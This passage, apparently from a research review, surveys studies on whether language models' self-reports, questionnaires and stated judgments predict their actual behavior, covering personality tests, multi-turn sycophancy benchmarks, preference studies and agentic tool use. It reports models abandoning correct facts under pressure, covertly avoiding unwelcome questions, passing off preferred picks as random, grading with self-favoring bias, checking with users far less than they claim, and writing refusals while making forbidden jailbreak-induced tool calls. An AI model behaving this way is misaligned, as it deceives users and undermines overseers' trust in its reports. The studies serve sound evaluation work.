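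The comparison between advice and self-reports used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human participants agreed, so that a model could not just follow an obvious norm. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-reports also often failed to predict how the models ranked on a trait. This is strong evidence against self-reports, because the self-report statements were about advice and the dilemmas were derived directly from those statements. The models also differed in their advice, so there were differences for the self-reports to predict. In a shorter account on Google's research site, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) note that even leading models leaned in different directions on dilemmas that divided people.

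The result about rankings is more convincing than the one about levels. A rating of 3 out of 7 and a rate of 55% are in different units, and the rate depends on how tempting the writers made each impulsive action. Andric (2025) has the same problem in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, which reports that 24 models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time. The first figure is the models' average agreement with statements about generosity, 5.65 on a seven-point scale, converted to a percentage. It is not a prediction of how often they will choose the generous option.

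Andric's behavioral measure was also a forced choice between two letters. His pilot study included a balanced option, and every model chose it every time. The forced version made the models easier to tell apart by removing the answer they all preferred.

Differences in level are easier to interpret when compared with human results. For *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built 11 decision tasks and kept only those that correlated with people's self-reports. They measured the gap between self-report and behavior as the average squared difference on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.445 for people and larger for 11 of 14 models. A tiny Qwen model had the smallest gap, but it scored near the midpoint on almost everything, so a small gap does not always indicate consistency.

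Behavior also varies with the model's role. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 forced-choice situations in which a model decides for itself, advises a user or carries out a task. Questionnaire scores differed from these choices by an average of 22.7 percentage points. But a model's profile when deciding for itself correlated only moderately (about 0.63) with its profile in the task settings, so no single self-report could closely match both.

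### Items that reveal what they measure

Models' self-reports are consistent even though they predict little about behavior. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* that this is because models recognize which trait each item measures. For example, a statement about having "a forgiving nature" clearly measures agreeableness. A model can then give a socially desirable answer to every item on that trait, and the answers will agree with one another however the model behaves elsewhere.

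The test used eight open models and 104 real user questions, each with five prepared responses. Earlier research had identified which values and traits people associate with each response. Given a trait's definition, the models were good at recognizing whether a questionnaire item measured it, with average scores between 0.69 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the average for the prepared responses was 0.09.

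Song and colleagues then reworded the questionnaire items to make them less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. Knowing which trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in a model's ratings on the original Big Five questionnaire, but only 24% on the reworded version. A questionnaire on values showed a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. Much of the apparent consistency of a Big Five profile may therefore come from the wording of the items.

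The researchers measured behavior by the probability that a model assigned to each prepared response. Two questionnaires on the same traits ranked those traits similarly within a model (average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77), but questionnaires and response probabilities agreed much less (0.11 to 0.31). These probabilities are only a stand-in for free text. The probability of a long passage depends on its length and phrasing as well as the values it expresses, so a trait can easily be hidden. Correcting for length did not eliminate the difference, but the effect of phrasing is harder to remove.

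### What two dozen models can show

Most of these comparisons involve between 8 and 25 models, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A standard approximation converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). With 25 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.09 is therefore compatible with a true one from about −0.32 to 0.47. Contreras could rule out a moderate link on average because he combined five factors, but he could not do so for every factor separately. He estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

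In Andric's study, self-reported altruism and altruistic choices correlated at 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66. The correlation was not statistically significant, but as Andric acknowledges, this does not show that the two are unrelated. A true correlation of 0.36 would be respectable by the standards of human personality research.

The models are also not independent. Several come from the same developer and share data and training methods, so 25 models may provide much less information than 25 people. Suppose ten models from one company score 2 for caution on the questionnaire and refuse 10% of requests, while ten from another score 4 and refuse 30%. The correlation is perfect, but it comes from a single difference between two companies, and any other difference between them could explain it.

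A high correlation between questionnaire scores and behavior across models suggests that the questionnaire is worth using to compare products, if the correlation holds up when each developer's models are left out in turn. A low correlation suggests that it is a poor guide for this purpose, provided that the models differ enough and the behavioral measure is reliable. Separating the effect of the trait on scores from the effect of the format requires a multitrait-multimethod design, which measures several traits in several formats. None of these correlations tests whether a change in a model's questionnaire scores carries over to its behavior in conversation.

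### When an intervention moves the self-report

A few of these studies included interventions, and most of those found that self-reports changed more readily than behavior. Song and colleagues gave models personas defined by age, gender, politics or education, then compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences between groups in a European survey. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of shifts have the same pattern and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.60 and 0.47 on two questionnaires but −0.03 for response probabilities. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas usually made self-reports more stable across conversations but did not restore the link with behavior in any model that had lost it.

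Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after instruction tuning. Questionnaire scores for socially desirable values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding response probabilities rose in seven and fell in five. Training changed the response probabilities in similar ways across models (average similarity 0.78), but these changes did not resemble the changes in questionnaire scores (−0.10). This is more direct evidence against transfer than any correlation across models, though it is still subject to the weaknesses of the probability measure.

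In ActTraitBench, Yang and colleagues assigned models personas that should score 4 or 2 on a trait. They report that behavior ended up further from the target score than self-reports did in 12 of 14 models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average distance from the target was 0.55 for behavior and 0.12 for self-reports. For GPT-4o, the two distances were almost equal.

But these figures also show that the personas changed behavior, generally in the intended direction. If a persona had no effect, a model would have the same behavior score x under the high and low versions. The distances |x − 4| and |x − 2| add up to at least 2, so their average would be at least 1. In all 14 models, the average distance for behavior was below 1, ranging from 0.32 to 0.92.

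The ActTraitBench result seems to conflict with *The Personality Illusion*, where personas had little effect on behavior. A likely reason is that each ActTraitBench task targets one narrow part of a trait, while *The Personality Illusion* tested whether general agreeableness would affect a specific kind of conformity. The scoring may also have made personas look more effective in ActTraitBench, because the judge model read the model's written reasons along with its decision, and those reasons could repeat the persona. Personas probably carry over to closely related decisions, though less faithfully than to questionnaires, and they may drift over a longer conversation.

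## Sycophancy and personas over many turns of conversation

Most of the behavior compared so far came from a single reply, or from a reply and one objection. Real conversations can run much longer. Each new message gives the user another chance to push back or make an emotional appeal, and each reply adds to the text the model reads before it answers again. So a model that passes a one-question test of sycophancy could still give in to the user later in a conversation.

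*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. A second language model played a user who mistakenly believed, for example, that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The simulated user read each reply, chose one of 24 tactics and argued back for up to 25 turns without giving in. The model under test "collapsed" if it asserted the mistaken belief as a general truth in its own voice. The table shows the share of conversations in which each of the four commercial models had collapsed by turns 5 and 25.

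| Model | False facts, turn 5 | False facts, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The models rank in the same order in every column. A five-turn test would have ranked these four correctly but badly understated how often each eventually collapsed. The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, so its own results may be biased.

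Emotional appeals seemed to work best. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of them, compared with 20.0% of faulty logical arguments. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. The models usually kept track of the facts even when they gave way. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek gave way at turn 12 while describing agreement as a lie in its private reasoning.

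The model's own earlier answers are part of the context too. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) isolates their effect by putting the same pressure either in the original prompt or in a second turn, after the model has written out its reasoning and answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replayed short conversations with different earlier answers. When nobody objected, models tended to stick to the answer already in the conversation. When a user asserted the opposite, an earlier answer with a written rationale reduced switching by only about 3 percentage points more than an answer alone.

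### Dana keeps arguing

Suppose Dana asks which figure best describes a typical rent, this time without giving her own view. The model recommends the median. Dana disagrees, and the model repeats its advice. She then mentions her 20 years in the business, and the model replies that the median is still better but that an experienced agent could reasonably use the mean. In her fourth message, she says a colleague mocked her over this and she needs someone on her side. The model apologizes and tells her the mean best describes a typical rent.

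A single-turn probe would record only the first reply, which is correct. A turn-of-flip measure would record 4, because the fourth reply is the first to abandon the original position. For a transcript rating, a judge reads the whole conversation. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 (a pass) to 4 (a failure that is central to a reply or persists across turns). Dana's conversation would probably score 4 on this scale, because the wrong recommendation is central to the last reply.

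Now suppose the model keeps its recommendation until Dana explains, in her fourth message, that she wants to estimate the total rent from all her flats. The mean is the right figure for that, since multiplying it by the number of flats gives the total. The model should change its recommendation, but a turn-of-flip measure does not distinguish this change from giving in.

| Measure | Dana only insists | Dana gives a good reason |
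|---|---|---|
| Single-turn probe | Correct | Correct |
| Turn of flip | 4 | 4 |
| Transcript rating | 4 (severe failure) | 1 (pass) |

Turn of flip also does not measure gradual weakening. Tang and colleagues score each reply from 4 (firm) to 0 (collapse), count every turn after a collapse as 0, and divide the total by the highest possible total. With a limit of five turns, a model whose replies score 4, 3, 2 and 0 gets (4 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0)/20, or 0.45. A model that scores 4 on each of its first three replies and then collapses gets 12/20, or 0.60, although both flip at turn four.

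### What each test counts as sycophancy

Yang and colleagues ran the SycEval pushback test on Tülu 3. In this test, a grader checks the model's answers before and after the objection against a reference answer. Any change in correctness counts toward the sycophancy rate, including from wrong to right, although the test also reports the two directions separately.

SYCON Bench (Hong et al., 2025) uses five-round conversations. In its debate setting, the model defends an assigned stance while the user repeats a disagreement word for word. A judge labels each reply as for, against or neutral toward the stance, and the test records the round in which the model first changes its stance (turn of flip) and how many times it changes (number of flips). The other two settings use questions that contain a stereotype or a false assumption.

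ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, scores single replies to requests for personal advice. Its scorers check whether a reply validates the user's feelings, hedges, or accepts the user's framing of the problem. Replies with more of these features count as more sycophantic.

FIGS is designed not to count every change of mind or kind word as a failure. Each of its 500 scenarios gives a simulated user a background and a plan, but the user adapts each of its five messages to what the model has just written. The judge then gives two ratings. The sycophancy rating covers seven rules, including resisting pressure and updating when the user supplies good evidence. The second rating covers whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared, represents it accurately and respects the user's choices. On a held-out set, the judge's agreement with a human rater was 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for the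 second rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Human raters agreed with each other about as much on another set (0.60 and 0.61).

Pulipaka and colleagues also examined the three older tests, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the assistant. They repeated SycEval's procedure on 400 questions. After the strongest objections, SycEval's original grader, GPT-4o, flagged 93 exchanges as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged only 40. The FIGS judge rated 20 of those 40 as not sycophantic. The researchers read these 20 and found that in 9 the assistant had corrected a wrong answer, and in 11 it had kept a correct answer that the grader misread.

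SYCON Bench's judge and flip counts recorded a flip in 25 of 55 FIGS scenarios in which the user brings valid new evidence. The FIGS judge passed 14 of those 25. It also failed 9 conversations with no flip, because the model had accommodated the user without changing sides. These results show that flip counts can mislead in more realistic conversations, but they are not strong evidence against SYCON Bench on its own material, where the user never gives a valid reason to change.

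The experiments on ELEPHANT are more damaging. The researchers had Luna write 50 pairs of equally warm replies, one reaching a justified conclusion and the other only endorsing the user. ELEPHANT's validation scorer flagged all 50 justified replies and 48 of the flattering ones. Its framing scorer did much better on these pairs, flagging 10% of the justified replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when the researchers varied the delivery style, it flagged at least 70% of correct replies in every style.

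Luna then wrote 200 deliberately cold replies. The validation scorer flagged 2.5% of them, while the FIGS judge failed 56.5% for how they treated the user. A developer who relied on ELEPHANT could therefore make a model colder and mistake that for less sycophancy.

### Whether the tests rank models alike

These replications used only one assistant model, so they can't show whether the tests rank models in the same order. The researchers don't claim that any of the older tests ranks models wrongly.

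Better evidence comes from Huang and Zhang, who varied one part of a test at a time. In their main experiment, models judged whether the narrator of a short moral story had done wrong. The user then either asserted the opposite verdict or challenged the model's answer without offering another. Models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again, so Huang and Zhang measured how often this happened with the user's pushback deleted and subtracted that rate to find the effect of the pushback.

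Different wordings of an opposing opinion produced similar rankings of the ten models (average correlation 0.82), as did different wordings of a challenge (0.88). But the average correlation between the two kinds of pushback was −0.01, so which model appears more sycophantic can depend on the kind of pushback tested. An opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of switching by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. These results fit Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that naming a wrong answer and expressing doubt involve largely different attention heads.

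The same experiment varied the format of the second answer. The model wrote a free reply ending in a verdict, answered yes or no, or chose between two lettered verdicts. For opposing opinions, the rankings of models in different formats agreed well, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.93. For bare challenges such as "are you sure?", the correlations were 0.30 to 0.63. A multiple-choice probe may be a good guide to which models yield to a stated opinion in free text, but a poor one for bare challenges. The free replies still had to end in one of two fixed verdicts, so agreement with ordinary conversation could be lower.

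A flip rate also depends on how undecided the model was initially. The opposing opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's switching by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its initial answers were most evenly split. An intervention that made a model more certain of its answers could therefore lower its flip rate without making it less deferential on hard cases.

On arithmetic questions, two models responded differently to the same kind of pushback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem, and for most kinds of pushback, it reached the correct answer at least 84% of the time when it did so. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any work, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones when faced with an opposing opinion. A single flip rate would not distinguish useful checking from simple deference.

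### Rating a conversation without a right answer

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire for the many conversations in which there is no correct answer for the model to abandon. An outside rater, rather than the model, fills it in after reading the conversation.

The researchers drew on earlier studies and dictionary definitions to write 30 statements about a chatbot, which 291 people rated after reading a conversation. Factor analysis identified eight statements that worked well, and the researchers restored eight others that they considered important. A second sample of 291 people reduced these 16 to a final eight, and a third sample of 295 largely confirmed the structure. The eight statements form three components:

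- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supports the user's view and does not disagree or question assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flatters excessively, seems eager to please and tries to win the user's favor.
- Excitement: it seems enthusiastic about the conversation and the user.

People in the second and third samples read conversations with chatbots that had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. The scale clearly separated the two kinds of chatbot, with average scores differing by 2.32 standard deviations in one sample and 1.57 in the other, both very large differences. But this was an easy test, because the instructions targeted almost exactly what the scale measures. Most interventions would produce subtler changes.

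Three language models then rated all 838 conversations, and their ratings of the two kinds of chatbot differed even more, by 4.47 to 5.09 standard deviations. The larger differences don't mean the models were better raters than people. People's ratings of excitement differed by only about 0.4 points on a five-point scale between the two kinds of chatbot, while the models' ratings differed by about 2 points. A single overall judgment of each chatbot may have affected the models' ratings on every item, although the models also rated more conversations than people did.

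The scale counts some warmth as sycophancy, which FIGS is designed to avoid. People who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic overall also tended to rate it as more empathetic (correlations of 0.32 and 0.24). Obsequiousness alone had no clear link with empathy. Reporting the three components separately would help show whether an intervention reduced flattery or just enthusiasm.

### Personas that fade

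Long conversations can also weaken a trait added by a prompt. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from before the first round to the end, and added the same test questions at each point to compare the answers after different amounts of conversation.

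To measure the Big Five traits, the researchers asked open-ended interview questions and had a judge model score the answers. As the dialogues went on, the scores moved away from the character's known personality and toward those of the same model without a persona. The paper charts this drift but gives no average figure for it. In a related analysis, the number of word patterns that distinguished the persona's answers from the default model's had fallen by 41% by the final round.

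During ordinary requests, the models were already playing their characters significantly worse by round 7, but in interviews the decline became significant only in the last rounds. Larger models also drifted, but less. Conversations of seven rounds are not unusual, though most users will never reach 100.

A questionnaire at the start of a new conversation will therefore tend to measure a persona when it is near its strongest. If a developer's system prompt makes a model score as more cautious at that point, the change may not last through a long series of requests for help with spreadsheets. Developers can easily check this with the researchers' method, by giving the model the same multiple-choice items after conversations of different lengths and seeing whether the score drifts too.

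### Interventions measured early and late

The best test of whether a short measure can stand in for a long one would apply an intervention and measure sycophancy both in the first reply and under sustained pressure. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) evaluates a post-training method on scientific questions in single-turn and multi-turn settings. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports that training with a reward split into several parts reduced sycophancy in five base models, even under kinds of pressure absent from the training data. But resisting a new kind of pressure once doesn't show that a model would resist it for 25 turns.

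In the FIGS results, models with an ordinary system prompt failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the conversations designed to test sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues then used a prompt that told each model to prioritize accuracy, and the failure rate fell for all eight models, to 7.4% for Gemini and 0.8% for Grok. The average fell from about 47% to 9%.

For each failed conversation, the judge quoted the sentence that showed the failure most clearly. Under both prompts, only 6% of these sentences came from the first reply. Failures that were clearest in the first reply fell from about 2.7% of all conversations to about 0.5%, a drop of around four-fifths, which is roughly the same as the drop for all failed conversations.

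So a test that stopped after the first reply would probably have detected the improvement, but it would have made sycophancy look rare even before the change. It would have found only about 11 failures per model before the change and 2 after, too few to compare models reliably. These figures are approximate because a conversation whose clearest failure came late may also have contained a milder one in the first reply. Both figures come from free-text replies, so they do not show that a multiple-choice score would have fallen in the same way.

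The accuracy prompt's effect showed little sign of fading over five replies. The last two replies contained 57% of the quoted failures under the ordinary prompt and 63% under the accuracy prompt. But the accuracy prompt also raised Gemini's failure rate from 5.5% to 41.8% in the scenarios designed to test how models respond to users' feelings and choices, a side effect that a sycophancy score would not reveal. A third prompt, which the researchers tuned against their own rules, asked for warmth as well as accuracy. It brought Gemini's failure rate in these scenarios down to 0.9%, but Gemini's sycophancy rate was 24.9%, compared with 7.4% under the accuracy prompt.

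## Stated choices compared with actions in agentic tasks

In an agentic task, a model uses tools over several steps, such as searching a user's files, editing a script and sending an email. Developers want to forecast this behavior from short answers because a bad edit or a sent email can be hard to undo. Researchers have tested such forecasts in two main ways. Some measure which outcomes a model prefers and check whether it works toward them. Others ask a model to judge an action and check whether it takes that action when it has the tools.

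### From pairwise choices to a utility ranking

To measure preferences, researchers usually show a model two outcomes at a time and record which one it chooses. They then look for a single number per outcome, called its utility, that would explain the choices. A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, assumes that the appeal of an outcome varies a little around its utility each time the model considers it. If outcome i has utility u_i and its appeal has a spread of σ_i, the probability of choosing i over j is

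P(i over j) = Φ((u_i − u_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. This is a close relative of the Bradley-Terry formula, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. A computer adjusts the utilities and spreads until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

Suppose three charities have fitted utilities of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6, and the denominator is 1 for every pair. The model should choose the first charity over the second 79% of the time and over the third 95%. To check the fit, researchers leave some choices out of the fitting and count how often the model picked the outcome with the higher utility in those choices.

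Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models among four kinds of outcome, involving religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and domain, so the choices form a consistent ranking. However, three of the domains described numbers of lives saved in various groups, so some of this consistency may come from models mostly picking the larger number.

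### Offering a model what it prefers

The researchers then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. They told the model it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The entries were essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each model completed every task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two entries without seeing which outcome was at stake.

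Across 8,400 pairs of entries, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. No model did reliably better for its preferred outcomes on any task. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays improved the win rate for preferred outcomes.

The prospect of a preferred outcome didn't improve the models' work, even though they had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Adding a plea to do well produced entries that won 76.8% of comparisons, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%.

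Harmful outcomes did affect the writing. When winning would fund a cause that most models are probably trained to oppose, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause. So models do not always ignore what their work is for. But a model's ranking of outcomes, most of which were good, did not predict how well it wrote, though an effect of a point or two is still possible.

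### Where preferences did predict behavior

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a much closer match between models' preferences and their advice. They compared every possible pair of 72 potential donation recipients to measure how five unnamed models ranked them. In separate queries, they asked which of two recipients a user should donate to. Within each model, the two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

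These figures are less surprising than they look, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question in the same format. Refusals are a better test because the researchers never asked the models about them. They measured refusals by counting the attempts needed to get a usable answer about each recipient, and all five models refused more often for recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). A user could not tell that the refusal depended on the charity.

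Preferences predicted the quality of work poorly here too. The models answered reading-comprehension questions that would supposedly win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect in any model on two sets of agentic tasks, one of general research problems and one of security challenges, but they used only ten recipients for these tasks and could easily have missed a small effect.

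*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that models' preferences can affect their answers. The researchers asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then had them choose at random between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, and usually presented the pick as random. In an agentic test, coding agents graded a file of responses that all came from one model but were labeled as coming from different ones. Claude Code gave higher scores to responses labeled as Claude Opus 3 than to those labeled as GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

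One plausible explanation for the differences between these studies is that preferences matter most when the model's answer directly determines the outcome, as with a recommendation, a tie-break or a grade. Writing a better essay helps only if the essay wins, and the model has to sustain the extra quality over hundreds of words. The evidence doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because Betley and colleagues found in an exploratory experiment that agents put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. Developers may therefore find that a forced-choice preference predicts a model's recommendations reasonably well but its diligence poorly.

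### Choosing a task and then doing it

Models can usually state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then began the work. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures, or writing 5 or 10 crossword clues. In others, they chose between two questions to answer or two professional assignments.

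The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices between questions and between assignments, adding a term to correct for position bias, which was large in several language models.

Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the difference was larger in more capable models. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. The estimated penalty was 310 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy. Ordinary sycophancy probes can't detect it because they give the model a question it has to answer. Dana wouldn't notice it in a chat either, but an agent that chooses the order of her queries might leave such a question until last.

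Some of the reported preferences are less convincing than others. The models' favorite questions were synthetic, built to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write anything, while the other questions came from Quora. Models also preferred well-written questions, so part of the apparent preference for "leisure" could be a preference for polished prose.

The design makes the choice more realistic, though the choice is still a short answer between two options. It shows which task a model picks when it has to do the work, but not how well the model then does that work or whether it would have chosen differently if no work had followed.

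### Preferences in games

Researchers can use games to observe preferences without asking about them. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, which grows and is then divided among everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player gains by holding back. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play this game and two others, one about avoiding a shared disaster and one about managing a shared resource. They also gave the models 15 established tests of preferences from behavioral economics. The models took on 24 personas with different priorities in both the games and the tests.

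Inferring a preference from a move in a game is difficult. A model may cooperate because it cares about the other player, because it expects a favor in return or because it has misjudged its opponent. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated two things together: what the model values (its own payoff, the other players' payoff, equality and the environment) and how it turns those values into moves. One part of their model sets the value of taking action a in situation s at

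Q(s, a) = E[ΔU + δV(s′)]

where ΔU is the immediate change in utility, V(s′) is the most the model can still gain from the situation that follows, E is the average over what might happen, and δ is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the future counts. Consider two models that care equally about a fishery. The one with a δ near 1 will leave fish to breed, while the one with a δ near 0 may overfish. A test that measured only how much they cared would give them the same score.

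Preferences estimated from the 15 tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but preferences and decision habits fitted in one game helped to predict play in the others. The short tests may have failed because each isolates one motive, while the games involve several conflicting motives. The games also share features that the tests lack, such as several rounds and other players to anticipate, so it is not surprising that play in one game is better predicted by another game than by the tests. The personas generally shifted play toward their intended priorities, by amounts that varied across games and models.

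Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use a related method for high-stakes decisions. They ask a model how likely each possibility is, record its decision, and then estimate how bad it considers each possible outcome, based on what would best explain that decision. This separates the model's beliefs from its priorities, because a model that orders a medical test might think the disease is likely, or think it is unlikely but very harmful to miss.

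### "Actions" that are still short answers

Some well-known evidence for a gap between what models say and what they do compares two kinds of short answer. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to produce 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 human values, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. A model first rated how far it agreed with the value, then chose between descriptions of the two actions without carrying out either.

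The researchers strengthened the design by using eight wordings for each question, shuffling the order of the actions, and having people from the relevant cultures check a sample of the material. But the headline measure, an F1 score, makes the gap between ratings and choices look larger than it is. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored only 0.564, where 1 is perfect agreement, yet its rating and its choice conflicted in just 15.5% of cases. The F1 score apparently counts only the cases in which the model rejected a value in at least one of the two tasks, so it leaves out the much more common cases in which the model accepted the value in both.

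Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, made a similar comparison. In one example, they asked a model whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupations, then had it choose "she" or "he" for a nurse. The model had no neutral option, so its answer may not reveal much about the principle. Wang and colleagues object that the study's "revealed preferences" were hypothetical, since nothing followed from the choice. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue more broadly that forced choices between two options mix genuine preferences with other influences on the answer. These studies are good evidence that general statements and specific choices can differ, but they don't show what a model would do with tools.

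### Judging an action and taking it

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared models' judgments with their real tool calls. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios about when an agent should check with its user. In one, a user asks an agent to clean generated files out of a downloads folder, and the proposed action is to move an image to the trash. A matching scenario differs only in that the action deletes the image permanently. Ten models judged each proposed action by choosing to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

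For 48 of the scenarios, the models also received the task itself, with 15 simulated tools and no mention of the proposed action. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. Using the judgments to estimate how often these two models would check with a user would have given figures that were far too high.

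Each model still tended to call the proposed tool more often in the scenarios it more often judged fit for action, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.75. But across the ten models, those that approved more actions tended, if anything, to take fewer (a rank correlation of −0.49).

Both results can be true because they compare different things. The invented figures below show how often two models judge that they should act, and how often they act.

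| Scenario | Model P, judges it should act | Model P, acts | Model Q, judges it should act | Model Q, acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a file to the trash | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Move a meeting | 40% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Delete a file permanently | 0% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 80% | 80% | 60% |

Each model is more likely to act in exactly the scenarios it rates as safer, so its ratings and actions are perfectly correlated. But P rates the scenarios as riskier than Q does and still acts more often, so a customer who chose P for its cautious ratings would get the less cautious agent.

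The negative correlation across models is weak evidence. It nearly disappeared when Pochampally removed the two Gemini models, and with only ten models, a correlation of −0.49 is compatible with a true value from about −0.86 to 0.20. A safer conclusion is that the judgments did not identify the more cautious agents. The correlations within models are stronger evidence because the same pattern appeared in all ten.

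The judgments depended on the format of the question. Across five equivalent formats, how often a model chose to act varied by between 4.2 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52.5 points (GPT-OSS-20B). Agreement with human labels was also an unreliable guide. A simple keyword rule agreed with the human labels more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. The rule was written after the benchmark, specifically to show that this could happen.

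A model's actions can differ from its stated judgments even when no values conflict. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model moving through a grid of walls toward a goal. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way anyway. Its moves fitted its estimated beliefs better when it reasoned first. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the researchers had to infer the model's values from its moves, and those values predicted fewer than half of its new moves.

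### Refusing in words while acting with tools

Most safety tests check whether a model's text refuses a harmful request, but an agent can write a refusal and make the harmful tool call in the same session. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured this mismatch in six models with simulated tools for fields such as medicine, finance and law. Most of the requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In one case, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while calling tools to retrieve and export patient records.

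The table shows the results with a neutral system prompt and with one that told the model to check that each tool call was authorized. The last two columns give the share of all sessions in which the model refused in text but made a forbidden call.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Refused but called, neutral | Refused but called, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
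| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

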